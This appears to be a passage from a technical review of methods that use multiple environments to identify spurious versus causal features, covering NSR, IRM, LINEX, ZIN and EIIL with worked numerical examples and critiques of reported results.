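Suppose three environments have shifts of −1, 1 and 1, the third is the reference, and every feature has a variance of 1 within each environment. For a spurious feature, the average distance is about 2.10 in the first environment and 1.13 in the second. The mean is 1.61 and the population variance is 0.24, so NSR is about 0.09. For a causal feature, the average distance is about 1.13 in both environments, so NSR is zero.

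If the shifts are 1, −1 and 0 instead, the first two environments are equally far from the reference. The average distance is 1.40 in both, so NSR is zero and the method misses the spurious feature.

Using the first environment as the reference solves this problem. The distances are then 2.10 and 1.40, and NSR is 0.04. Vlontzos and colleagues suggest, as a cautious option, trying every environment as the reference and keeping the highest score. In their SCM, this always works if there are at least three environments and the shifts are not all identical, because at least one environment is then at unequal distances from the others.

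Other failures are harder to avoid. When the shifts are small compared with the variation inside each environment, halving them cuts the score to about a sixteenth. The score also falls when a feature mixes a causal feature with a spurious one. For an even mixture, the slope that Vlontzos and colleagues fitted to their own simulation implies a cut to about a sixth. They report a cut to a sixteenth, but that rate applies only when the mixture is almost entirely causal.

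### Results on simulated data

Vlontzos and colleagues measure success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen spurious feature gets a higher score than a randomly chosen causal one. Guessing would give 0.5. With five environments, and shifts between environments as large as the variation within each one, AUROC was 1.000 in all 30 runs, even with 200 records per environment.

When two environments were equally far from the reference, AUROC fell to 0.58, and to 0.32 when the shifts were larger. Larger shifts pushed it below chance because they raise the average sensitivity to a spurious feature, so random error is a smaller fraction of that average. Changing the shifts from (0, 1, −1) to (0, 1, −0.4) brought AUROC back to 1.000.

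Vlontzos and colleagues also compared NSR with scores derived from IRM and invariant causal prediction. With shifts of 1, −1 and 0, the IRM score had an AUROC of 1.00 and NSR had 0.47. With shifts of −1, 1 and 1, the IRM score had 0.87 and NSR had 1.00. They conclude that the methods complement each other. But NSR's low AUROC in the first case depends on keeping the third environment as the reference. The other scores are also simplified versions that assess one feature at a time, whereas invariant causal prediction tests sets of features.

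In another simulation, they applied NSR to ordinary and ridge regression, random forests, gradient-boosted trees and small neural networks. AUROC was at least 0.992 for all five. The Kendall correlation between any two models' rankings of the eight features was 0.53 to 0.61, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. If two models agreed on which four features were spurious but ordered the features within each group at random, the expected correlation would be 0.57. So the models agreed on which features were spurious but agreed little on the order within each group.

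### The bike-sharing results

The main test on real data uses 17,379 hourly records from a bike-sharing scheme, divided by month into five environments. Vlontzos and colleagues count eight of the 12 features as causal, including temperature, hour and whether it is a working day, and the other four (season, month, weekday and year) as non-causal. They rank the features from most to least stable and report what share of the top seven are causal.

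| Method | Causal features among the top seven | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| NSR with a linear model | 68% | 0.48 |
| NSR with Shapley values | 75% | 0.66 |
| NSR with permutation importance | 75% | 0.69 |
| Average of the three rankings | 71% | 0.61 |
| Size of LASSO regression coefficients | 58% | 0.51 |
| Random ranking (expected) | 67% | 0.50 |

In the text, the best result is six of the eight causal features in the top seven. That would give a precision of 6/7 (86%) and a recall of 6/8 (75%). The F1 score, which combines the two, would then be 0.80, but the published score is 0.70. An average of 5.25 hits would fit that score, and would also give a precision of 75%. A fractional number of hits is possible because the results are averages over several kinds of shift.

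A random ranking would place 4.67 causal features in the top seven on average, so the best versions of NSR beat chance by about half a feature. The 17-point lead over LASSO overstates the gain, because LASSO did worse than chance. The Shapley version scored 75% when Vlontzos and colleagues restricted the random forests to keep them from memorising the data, and 66% when they didn't.

They also report that a significance test classified 10 of the 12 features correctly, with four false negatives and no false positives. These figures are inconsistent, because four errors would leave only eight features classified correctly.

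The choice of environments makes NSR likely to misclassify some features. Average temperature is listed as causal, but NSR will probably flag it as spurious because it differs by 6.2 to 9.4 °C between the groups of months. NSR will probably also treat the weekday as causal, although it is listed as spurious, because weekdays are about equally common in every group.

In a second test, on wine quality, six of the 11 features are causal. Between 50% and 57% of the seven top-ranked features were causal, compared with the 55% expected from a random ranking.

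### What the score measures

A feature gets the same score whether a linear model gives it a weight of 2 or 0.01, because the weight cancels. Vlontzos and colleagues present this as an advantage, since NSR can detect a spurious feature that has only a small weight. But it also means the score doesn't measure reliance. It sorts features by how their distributions shift, which an analyst could do without a model by comparing each feature's distribution between hospitals.

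The significance test also checks whether a feature has the same distribution in every environment. Even a causal feature scores slightly above zero in a finite sample, so Vlontzos and colleagues shuffle the environment labels many times to see how high the score could rise by chance.

Their SCM makes the problem worse. The outcome depends only on the causal features, so the spurious ones add no information once the causal ones are known, and the best linear predictor gives them a weight of zero. A regression trained on a large sample gives them tiny weights because of sampling error, and NSR still flags them. Vlontzos and colleagues chose settings for the random forests in the simulations that kept the trees from splitting only on causal features. An AUROC of 1.000 therefore shows that NSR can find features that shift, including some that the model barely uses.

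A shift in distribution isn't a reliable sign that a feature is spurious either. In the earlier hospital example, age causes pneumonia, but one hospital has older patients than the other. Given a third hospital, NSR would flag age as spurious. Vlontzos and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend checking that the causal features have stable averages, but this check requires knowing which features are causal.

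Invariant causal prediction identified age as a cause only because the age mix differed between the hospitals, whereas NSR gets age right only if the mix is the same.

NSR can also miss a spurious feature whose distribution is stable. Vlontzos and colleagues open with a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 88% accuracy at its own hospital and 62% at a partner hospital. It relies on the day of the week, because the first hospital's weekend triage concentrated severe cases on certain days. The relationship between the day and readmission differs between the hospitals. But if the share of patients admitted on each day is the same at every hospital, a linear model's NSR for the day of the week is zero, and the method counts it as causal.

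### Adding a measure of reliance

The simplest remedy is to report the mean of S_j(e) as well as NSR. The table extends the earlier example with shifts of −1, 1 and 1.

| Weight in the model | Does the feature's distribution shift? | Mean sensitivity | NSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 2.26 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 3.23 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | Yes | 0.016 | 0.09 |

The features in the last two rows have the same NSR, but only the one with a weight of 2 has much effect on the model's output. For yes-or-no decisions, mean sensitivity is also easy to interpret, because it is the share of decisions that change when the feature is replaced.

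*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines a related measure called model reliance, which is the model's average error after scrambling a feature, divided by its normal average error. A value of 2 means scrambling doubles the error, and 1 means it makes no difference.

Model reliance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature, which can differ from how much its decisions depend on it. Suppose a hospital tosses a coin to choose the machine for each patient. The crude classifier that outputs "pneumonia" for every portable X-ray is then wrong half the time, both before and after scrambling, so its model reliance on the machine is 1. But the machine is the only feature the classifier uses, and scrambling it changes half of the classifier's decisions.

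Work on text classifiers shows why reliance needs its own test. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) studied two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Some superficial cues predict the answer in these data, such as the word "never", which is associated with contradiction. One language model edited each cue out of the text while trying to preserve the relationship between the sentences, and another checked that the relationship was unchanged. Ravuru and Srivastava then measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated answer fell.

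BERT relied on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six. Since both learned from the same data, comparing the data alone could not reveal this difference. This makes the agreement between models in the NSR simulations less reassuring, because a measure of reliance should differ when models use different features. However, when a text contained several cues, the editor usually removed them together, so some of the effect attributed to one cue may come from another.

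Replacing features can also create impossible records, for which a model's output may be arbitrary. This doesn't affect NSR for linear models, because the change in output depends only on the feature being replaced. For other models, a replacement value from a different hospital may fit the rest of the record especially badly.

To reduce this problem, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, transform the data to a normal distribution, predict the feature from the other features, and shuffle only the part that the other features can't predict. The new records stay closer to the real ones, but the result measures only what the feature contributes beyond the others. If two features are nearly identical, shuffling either one this way changes almost nothing, even if the classifier relies heavily on one of them.

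One alternative in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), retraining the model on scrambled data, also avoids extrapolation, but it produces a different model from the one whose decisions need explaining.

Comparing environments is better suited to explaining why a model's average output differs between them. *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) attributes such a difference to changes in the shares of readable subgroups, such as loan applicants who have a job. It takes the subgroups from the branches of a decision tree, switches their shares from one environment's values to the other's in every combination, and averages the effect of each switch on the model's output. A separate term covers whatever the subgroups don't explain.

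In one example, a random forest's average predicted probability of breast cancer was 25.3 percentage points lower for cases reported after January 1989 than for those from that month. An increase in the share of cases with low values for the feature "normal nucleoli" accounted for most of the fall. Bewley and colleagues chose this explanation because its tree left the least unexplained of the 100 trees, 0.4% compared with 31.2% for the worst. A different tree might attribute the fall to other subgroups. Unlike NSR, this method reflects how the model uses a subgroup, because a change in the subgroup's share matters only if it changes the output. It doesn't classify features as causal or spurious.

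### From numerical predictions to decisions

The NSR theorem covers linear predictors of a numerical outcome, and every model that Vlontzos and colleagues name in their experiments also predicts numbers. Using NSR on a classifier therefore extends the method. For logistic regression, the theorem applies to the log-odds, which are a weighted sum of the features, but not to the yes-or-no decision.

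To see the difference, take the shifts −1, 1 and 1 again, with the third environment as the reference. Suppose there are two independent features, one causal and one spurious, each with a variance of 1. The causal feature has a mean of zero. The model adds the two features, and the classifier outputs "yes" if the sum is above 1.

| Output | Feature replaced | Sensitivity, first environment | Sensitivity, second environment | NSR |
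|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Causal | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0 |
| Sum | Spurious | 2.10 | 1.13 | 0.09 |
| Decision | Causal | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Decision | Spurious | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

NSR gives the causal feature the higher score when applied to the classifier's decisions. In the first environment, the shift in the spurious feature leaves most records far below the threshold, so replacing the causal feature rarely changes the decision. An analyst who can see the classifier's scores should therefore apply NSR to those scores instead.

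That doesn't help when features interact. For example, the three-coin classifier outputs X1 if X3 = 0 and X2 if X3 = 1. Suppose X1 and X2 are fair coins at three hospitals, while X3 equals 1 for 10%, 50% and 90% of their patients. With the middle hospital as the reference, replacing X1 changes 45% of decisions at the first hospital and 5% at the third, which gives an NSR of 0.64. X2 gets the same score. Replacing X3 changes 25% of decisions at both hospitals, so X3 gets a score of zero although it is the only feature whose distribution shifts.

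Splitting the inputs on X3 removes this problem. In the part where X3 = 0, replacing X1 changes half the decisions at every hospital, so X1's NSR is zero, as it should be for a feature whose distribution is stable. Sensitivity is easier to compare between environments when the classifier follows one simple rule within each part.

### Treating the neighbourhood of an input as environments

An earlier method, LINEX, uses agreement between environments to explain individual decisions. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a more stable alternative to LIME. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, runs the classifier on them, and fits a linear model to the outputs. That model's weights are the explanation, but they can differ greatly between similar inputs.

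LINEX draws two or more random samples from the altered copies and treats each sample as an environment. Each environment has its own set of weights, and the explanation is the sum of these sets. LINEX adjusts one environment's weights at a time, keeping each weight between −γ and γ, so that the sum fits that environment's copies as well as possible. It stops when changing any one environment's weights would no longer improve the fit to that environment's copies.

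Dhurandhar and colleagues prove what the result must be for two environments. Let a and b be the weights a feature would get from each environment alone.

- If a and b have opposite signs, the feature gets a weight of zero.
- If they have the same sign, it gets whichever is closer to zero.

The proof assumes that the features are independent within each environment and that a separate limit on the total size of the weights has no effect. The limit γ must also be large enough.

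For example, let γ = 1, a = 0.5 and b = −0.2. One environment keeps raising its weight to bring the sum to 0.5, while the other keeps lowering its weight to bring the sum to −0.2. The weights end at 1 and −1, so the sum is zero. If b is 0.2 instead, the weights end at 1 and −0.8, and the sum is 0.2. With an odd number of environments, the sum is the median of the weights fitted to each environment separately.

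Dhurandhar and colleagues illustrate this with a function that rises steadily in one direction but rises and then falls in another. Two neighbourhoods of different sizes gave the second direction weights of −0.033 and 0.084. Fitting one model to all the copies gave it a weight of 0.029, and LINEX gave it a weight of zero.

The tests of LINEX covered five datasets of tables, images and text. LINEX was significantly better than the existing methods in 21 of 40 comparisons and worse in five. Most of its advantage was in stability. On a dataset of iris flowers, the average difference between the explanations of neighbouring flowers was 0.319 with LIME and 0.044 with LINEX. Averaging the LIME explanations from the two environments gave a difference of 0.143, so averaging alone accounts for some of the gain.

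Greater stability sometimes came with lower fidelity. On images of clothing, LINEX's average error in reproducing the classifier's output was 0.100, compared with 0.001 for a version of LIME that uses realistic copies. Blanking out the pixels LINEX ranked highest changed the classifier's output more overall than blanking out the other method's. But Dhurandhar and colleagues show six images near the boundary between two classes where blanking out the other method's top pixels changed the decision, for instance from "sneaker" to "sandal", and blanking out LINEX's did not.

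Experts also reviewed LINEX's explanations of a financial institution's fraud detector and found that they made sense for 913 of 1,000 invoices. This is weak evidence of fidelity because a correct explanation can look wrong to an expert, as with the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective.

In the main experiments, LINEX's environments are random samples of the same altered copies, so they differ only by chance. None of its environments come from an SCM. Agreement between environments suggests that a feature's effect on the output is stable near one input. It isn't evidence that the feature causes the label or has the same distribution at other hospitals.

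A weight of zero also doesn't mean that the classifier ignores the feature. In the simulation used earlier to illustrate GADGET, the effect of X1 changes direction at X3 = 0. LINEX would therefore tend to give X1 little or no weight for an input with X3 close to zero, whereas splitting the data at X3 = 0 keeps both effects.

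## How many environments are needed?

The number depends on what the analyst wants to recover. Three environments can be enough to recover a whole causal graph, while a linear method that has to discard 50 spurious features may need 51. These figures apply to comparisons between environments. The theorems behind them don't establish how many parts are needed to describe a classifier.

### Discarding spurious features

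For the linear version of invariant risk minimization (IRM), Arjovsky and colleagues prove that if a predictor built on a learned representation is invariant across enough environments, it is invariant across all valid ones. The number needed is roughly d − r + d/r, where d is the number of features and r is the number of independent combinations of them that the representation keeps. The environments must also be in "general position", which means roughly that none is redundant given the others. With ten features, the formula gives 7 environments for r = 5 and 19 for r = 1.

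Arjovsky and colleagues call this result pessimistic and say that two environments were often enough in their experiments. In one set of simulations with 20 features and three environments, IRM estimated the weights more accurately than the comparison methods, although the formula gives 12 environments for r = 10. They suspect that in some problems two environments are enough because only the causal relationship can be the same in both, but they have no theorem that identifies those problems.

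*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) finds an exact threshold on the number of environments in a simpler model. The label has two values, and all the features are normally distributed given the label. Some features have the same distribution given the label in every environment. The spurious features vary in d_s independent directions, and their averages differ between environments. The classifier receives a linear mixture of all the features.

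With more than d_s environments, IRM finds the best predictor that doesn't use the spurious features. With d_s or fewer, some predictor that uses the spurious features also satisfies IRM's condition and has lower training error, so IRM selects it instead. A predictor that doesn't use the spurious features can still use effects of the label as well as its causes, because an effect can also be invariant, like fever in the earlier hospital example.

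A small example shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose half the patients at each hospital have pneumonia, and two spurious features, X-ray brightness and patient tilt, are independent given the diagnosis, each with a variance of 1. The table shows each feature's average among patients with pneumonia. The averages among the other patients are the same size but have the opposite sign.

| Hospital | Brightness | Tilt | Sum |
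|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 2 |

At the first two hospitals, the log-odds of pneumonia given the sum are three times the sum, so a classifier that uses only the sum satisfies IRM's condition. It is right for 98% of patients at both hospitals, but would be right for 2% at a hospital where the signs are reversed.

The problem appears at the third hospital, where the log-odds are only twice the sum. No other weighting of brightness and tilt works either, because a weighted sum has the same average at the first two hospitals only if the weights are equal, and equal weights fail at the third. In general, each environment adds one equation, and the unknowns are the d_s weights and the average that all environments must share. With fewer than d_s + 1 equations, a solution with non-zero weights always exists.

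*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) lowers the number by using every class. The method averages the features of each class in each environment. Invariant features have the same class averages everywhere, so any difference between environments must lie in a spurious direction. E environments give E − 1 independent differences per class, or (E − 1)k for k classes. Finding all d_s spurious directions takes d_s independent differences, so the method needs ⌈d_s/k⌉ + 1 environments, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

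With 12 spurious dimensions and three classes, five environments are enough, because they give four differences for each class, or 12 in total. With two classes, seven environments are enough. But if the averages of the two classes are always mirror images, as in the table above, the second class adds no information and the number rises to 13.

Wang and colleagues also show that two environments are enough if the variance of the spurious features differs between them. Their model gives all the spurious features in an environment the same variance, so a single change in variance is enough to identify them all. In simulations with five spurious dimensions, the method based on averages matched the ideal predictor once there were six environments. The method based on variances matched it with two environments whose variances differed.

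### Recovering a causal graph

Under other assumptions, three environments are enough to recover the whole causal graph, however many variables it has. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (Montagna, 2025) proves this for a base environment and two auxiliary ones. The mechanisms can be non-linear, but they must be invertible and the same in every environment. There must be no hidden common causes, and the noise terms must be normally distributed with variances that change between environments. *Causal learning with the invariance principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) drops the requirement that the noise be normal.

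The proof needs two auxiliary environments because it removes two unknowns. Suppose X1 causes X2, and take the slope of the data's log-density with respect to X2. Subtracting the first auxiliary environment's slope from the base environment's removes a term that is the same in both. This leaves the product of an unknown factor, set by the mechanism, and a factor that depends only on the noise in X2. The second auxiliary environment gives another product with the same unknown factor, so dividing one product by the other cancels it. The resulting ratio depends only on the noise in X2, so it is independent of X1. The corresponding ratio for X1 is normally not independent of X2, and this difference shows which variable is the cause.

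Every noise term, including the label's, has to change between environments. Invariant causal prediction requires the label's noise to stay the same, so no single set of hospitals can satisfy the assumptions of both methods.

*Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) considers data that are linear mixtures of d hidden causal variables, which affect one another linearly. About log d environments are enough to recover the hidden variables and their graph, if each environment holds several of those variables constant. The analyst also needs an environment with no such intervention, and data at two noise levels.

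For any two hidden variables, some environment must include an intervention on the first but not the second, and another must include the reverse. Four environments can distinguish six variables, because there are six different pairs of environments in which to hold a variable constant. Ten environments, taken in groups of five, can distinguish 252. If each environment could include an intervention on only one variable, the number of environments would have to grow in proportion to the number of variables. Lee and colleagues mention gene-editing experiments that perturb several genes at once as a suitable application. Differences between ordinary hospitals are unlikely to follow the required pattern of interventions.

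### The results side by side

| Goal | Main assumptions | Environments needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear IRM predictor that is invariant everywhere | Linear model, environments in general position | About d − r + d/r | Arjovsky and colleagues |
| IRM predictor that ignores d_s spurious dimensions | Linear mixing, normal features, two classes | d_s + 1 | Rosenfeld and colleagues |
| Invariant features, from the averages of k classes | Linear mixing, class averages that vary in enough directions | ⌈d_s/k⌉ + 1 | Wang and colleagues |
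| Invariant features, from variances | Linear mixing, one shared variance for the spurious features, which changes | 2 | Wang and colleagues |
| Sorting a trained linear model's features with the Normalised Sensitivity Ratio (NSR) | Only spurious features shift, by unequal distances from the reference | 3 | Vlontzos and colleagues |
| Causal graph of recorded variables | Invertible mechanisms, no hidden common causes, normal noise with changing variances | 3 | Montagna |
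| The same, without normal noise | Invertible mechanisms, no hidden common causes, changes in every noise term | 3 | Montagna and Locatello |
| Hidden causal variables and their graph | Linear model, interventions on several variables at once, two noise levels | About log d, plus one without interventions | Lee and colleagues |

Here d is the number of features, except in the last row, where it is the number of hidden variables. Most of the results also assume unlimited data from each environment.

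Only the NSR result is about an already trained model. Wang and colleagues apply their method to trained image classifiers, but they replace the last layer, so the new classifier's rules may not describe the old one. In a test of distinguishing waterbirds from landbirds, with water and land backgrounds as the two environments, the replacement raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 63% to 76% using averages and to 82% using variances.

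### Why the count is a poor guide

Suppose the third hospital in the brightness example had averages of 0 and 3 instead of 1 and 1. The sum would then be 3, as at the first two hospitals, so the misleading classifier would pass there too. Adding a hundred more hospitals wouldn't expose it if their averages also added up to 3. Splitting one hospital's records at random doesn't help either, because the groups have the same distribution apart from chance differences.

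Symmetric changes can also cancel, as they did for NSR with three environments, and adding more environments at the same distance from the reference doesn't help. Vlontzos and colleagues also tested five environments, a reference with a shift of 0 and four others with shifts of 1, −1, 1 and −1, and NSR did no better than guessing.

The same can happen when inferring the direction of an arrow. Let X2 be X1 plus noise, each with a variance of 1. Predicting X1 from X2, which is the wrong direction, gives a slope of 1/2. If only the variance of X1 doubles in another environment, the slope becomes 2/3, which reveals the mistake. If both variances double, the slope is still 1/2 and the mistake goes undetected. Montagna has to exclude proportional changes of this kind.

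The kind of change between environments matters as well as the number of environments. Montagna's proof uses the shape of the noise distribution, so shifts in the noise's average don't help, whereas NSR and the class-average method depend on shifts in averages. Patel's conditions for invariant causal prediction specify which differences the environments must reveal, not how many environments are needed.

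Even when the environments are informative enough, the method may choose the wrong predictor. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two inputs. The label Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The input X1 equals Y 90% of the time in every environment, while X2 equals Y 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. In a test environment, X2 equals Y only 10% of the time.

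The invariant predictor is 0.8 × X1, the average label given X1. If a predictor is invariant across two environments of this kind, it is invariant across the whole family, because the probabilities change linearly with how often X2 is wrong.

However, IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, uses a weaker condition, and a very large penalty leads to a different predictor. The table gives each predictor's output when X1 = 1, and the output changes sign when both inputs do. The loss is half the average squared difference between the output and the label.

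| Predictor | Output if X2 = 1 | Output if X2 = −1 | Loss, training environments | Loss, test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Original IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |

The practical version's predictor is slightly too confident when the inputs agree and not confident enough when they disagree. These two errors cancel in every environment because the penalty measures only the effect of scaling all the outputs together. The predictor therefore incurs no penalty even though it isn't invariant, which answers the question that Arjovsky and colleagues left open. Adding more training environments in which X2 is wrong less than 28% of the time doesn't change which predictor is chosen.

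The failure changes the size of the outputs but not their sign. Except for "always 0", every predictor in the table gives an output with the same sign as X1, so if a positive output means "yes", they all make the same decisions and are right 90% of the time. The rule "output X1" would have a fidelity of 100% for each of them. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured images of digits with the same probabilities, practical IRM did about as well as ordinary training.

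Adding environments can make it harder to find an invariant predictor when the data contain sampling error. In another example, the original and practical versions of IRM both find an invariant predictor from three environments. Kamath and colleagues then changed the probabilities by at most half a percentage point, an error that could come from a limited sample. After the change, no useful predictor satisfied the practical version's condition exactly in all three environments, and the method returned a predictor that always outputs 0. A softer penalty can tolerate such differences, but the analyst has to choose its strength.

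For non-linear predictors, the counting argument may fail completely. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses spurious features except on inputs close to those in the training environments. With 100 spurious dimensions, one version differs from the ideal predictor on at most about four in a million training inputs, so it incurs almost no penalty. But it can be wrong almost every time at a sufficiently different hospital where the spurious associations are reversed. The proof shows that such predictors exist but does not show that training will find them. Still, good results from any number of hospitals may not carry over to one with very different patients.

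### The cost of more parts

Splitting the data more finely to make up for a lack of environments quickly reduces the number of cases in each part, because m yes-or-no variables give 2^m parts. The table starts with 10,000 patients. Its last column assumes that the variables are independent and that each is "yes" for 20% of patients.

| Variables | Parts | Average patients per part | Expected patients with "yes" for all variables |
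|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2,500 | 400 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,250 | 80 |
| 4 | 16 | 625 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 156 | 0.6 |

If a rule matches 90% of the decisions in a random sample of 10,000, the 95% margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points. With 156 patients, it is nearly 5 points. The fidelity estimate is least certain for the smallest part, which can be tiny even when there are few parts. For example, the waterbird data contain 4,795 training images in four groups, but only 56 show waterbirds on land. A fidelity of 90% in that group would have a margin of about 8 points.

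Small environments cause the same difficulty. Patel's error bound depends on the size of the smallest environment, because the method has to estimate the label's distribution well in each one. Adding a hospital with 50 patients to two hospitals with 5,000 each could make the bound up to about ten times larger, so the analyst may do better to leave that hospital out. For NSR, Vlontzos and colleagues recommend the linear version when environments have fewer than about 1,000 records.

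More parts also produce more false findings. Suppose a feature matters in none of 64 parts, and an analyst tests for its effect in each one at the 5% significance level. On average, about three tests will give a positive result, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 96%. Dividing the significance level by the number of tests controls the false positives but makes real effects harder to detect, especially in small parts.

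Searching for rules carries a similar risk. If a part has ten patients and the analyst tries 1,000 unrelated rules, each no better than a coin toss, there is a 62% chance that at least one matches all ten decisions. If the analyst can run the classifier on new inputs from the part, a rule that matched by luck will soon fail. New inputs don't help with questions about the label, since the classifier can't supply the true diagnosis.

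### How many parts does a classifier need?

The number of parts depends on the classifier, the kinds of rules and boundaries the analyst allows, and the fidelity required. A classifier that outputs "pneumonia" for everyone over 65 needs only one part, even if its data come from 20 hospitals. The three-coin classifier needs two parts for one-feature rules to match it perfectly, even if all the data come from one hospital, but only one part if 75% fidelity is enough.

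The number of parts needed can depend greatly on which boundaries are allowed. Suppose a classifier takes ten coins, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. If an analyst can define parts only by fixing the values of individual coins, a perfect one-feature rule in each part requires fixing nine coins, which gives 512 parts. If the analyst can also split on whether an odd number of the first nine coins are 1, two parts are enough. The output is the opposite of the tenth coin when that number is odd and the same as the tenth coin when it is even.

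## Can the split be found when nobody has labelled the environments?

Nobody can recover the environments from features and labels alone, because the same pooled records could come from different sets of environments with different invariant features. An analyst needs extra information or an assumption about which features are spurious. Several methods make such an assumption and split the data by a trained classifier's mistakes. This can help train a more robust classifier, but it works poorly for explaining an existing one, because the part a record falls into depends on its true label.

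### Two processes behind the same data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example with two yes-or-no features, X1 and X2, and a yes-or-no label Y. Half the records come from each of two environments, but nobody recorded which. In the pooled data, X1 matches the label in 75% of records and X2 in 85%, and whether one matches is independent of whether the other does. Two different SCMs fit these data:

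| | First process | Second process |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the label | X1 | X2 |
| Effect of the label | X2 | X1 |
| How often X1 matches Y in each environment | 75%, 75% | 80%, 70% |
| How often X2 matches Y in each environment | 80%, 90% | 85%, 85% |
| Invariant feature | X1 | X2 |

Every combination of X1, X2 and Y has the same probability under both processes. For example, X1 and X2 both match Y in 63.75% of records under either process. Collecting more records therefore doesn't help, and an algorithm given only the pooled data will be wrong about at least one of the processes. With environment labels, the answer is easy to find, because only one feature matches Y equally often in both environments.

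Lin and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any pooled data with spurious features, there is another process that generates the same distribution but in which at least one of those features is invariant.

### What extra information is enough

*ZIN* addresses this with an additional variable Z, such as the date or place of each record. The method searches simultaneously for features that predict the label well and for a way of grouping the records by Z so that the relationship between those features and the label differs most between groups. It measures this difference by how much the predictions improve when each group gets its own classifier.

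Z must meet two conditions:

- **Z adds nothing to the invariant features.** For every grouping ρ(Z), H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v), where X_v stands for the invariant features and H is the entropy, or remaining uncertainty, of the label.
- **Z exposes every spurious feature.** For each one, some grouping by Z changes its relationship with the label.

Given some technical assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for the method to find the invariant features. If the first fails, the method leaves out an invariant feature, and if the second fails, it includes a spurious one.

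In the hospital example, the date of admission would work as Z if age affected pneumonia the same way every year while the use of portable machines changed. As in invariant causal prediction, Z must not directly affect the label or be affected by it. Checking from data that Z does not directly affect the label would require already knowing the invariant features, so choosing Z depends on knowing how the data arose.

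In one simulation, a spurious relationship weakened halfway through the period. The method used the time of each record and classified 85.4% of cases correctly in the worst test environment, compared with 85.5% for invariant risk minimization (IRM), which was given the true environments, and 57.3% for ordinary training.

A weakly informative Z helps much less. In a test on celebrity photographs, the task was to detect smiling, which was spuriously correlated with gender. With one other annotation as Z, worst-case accuracy was 47.6%, the same as for ordinary training. With seven annotations, such as youth and glasses, it rose to 67.3%. IRM reached 75.0% with environments based on gender.

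### The same problem in graph data

Mixing environments can also erase the difference in strength between an invariant and a spurious feature. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, show this for classifiers of graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms joined by bonds. Each graph in their example has an invariant piece and a spurious piece. The invariant piece doesn't match the label in 20% of graphs in each environment, while the spurious piece doesn't match it in 10% of graphs in one environment and 30% in the other.

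If the environments are equally large, both pieces disagree with the label 20% of the time in the pooled data. Swapping their roles gives the same pooled data, so any algorithm given only that data must fail for one of the two versions.

Chen and colleagues propose two assumptions to remove the ambiguity. The relationship between each spurious piece and the label must change between environments, and the same piece must have the stronger relationship with the label in every environment. They say this also resolves the example in *ZIN*. But both processes in that example meet the second assumption, because the spurious feature is always the stronger one in the first process and always the weaker one in the second. An analyst still has to know which case applies. Chen and colleagues supply this knowledge by requiring an assistant model that is sensitive to the spurious piece, and then split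 the graphs by whether that model's prediction is correct.

### EIIL: the worst split for a reference classifier

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, also start from a classifier they expect to rely on spurious features. Their method, EIIL, has three steps.

1. Train a reference classifier in the ordinary way.
2. Keep it fixed, and give each training record a probability of belonging to each of two environments. Adjust these probabilities to make IRM's penalty for the reference classifier as large as possible.
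3. Train a new classifier on these environments, using either IRM or Group DRO, a method that minimises the error in the worst-performing group.

Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference classifier uses only a spurious feature, the split that most violates invariance separates the records where that feature matches the label from those where it doesn't. If the classifier outputs the feature itself, this split separates its correct decisions from its incorrect ones.

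Applying this split to the example in *ZIN* shows why EIIL can work and why it can fail. A classifier trained on the pooled data will output X2, the more accurate feature. X2 then matches the label in every record of the correct group and in none of the incorrect group, while X1 matches in 75% of each. X1 therefore looks invariant, but it is invariant only in the first process.

Lin and colleagues confirmed this with coloured images of handwritten digits, where X1 is the digit's shape and X2 its colour. In the test data, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. The table shows test accuracy.

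| Method | Environment labels? | Shape invariant | Colour invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL did as well as IRM when its assumption was right, and worse than guessing when it was wrong.

EIIL raised accuracy in the worst of the four groups from 60.3% to 78.7% on the Waterbirds photographs, where most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Group DRO, which was given the true groups, reached 84.6%. Creager and colleagues got better environments when they did not fully train the reference classifier, probably because networks learn easy features such as the background first.

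### Heterogeneous Risk Minimization: alternating two steps

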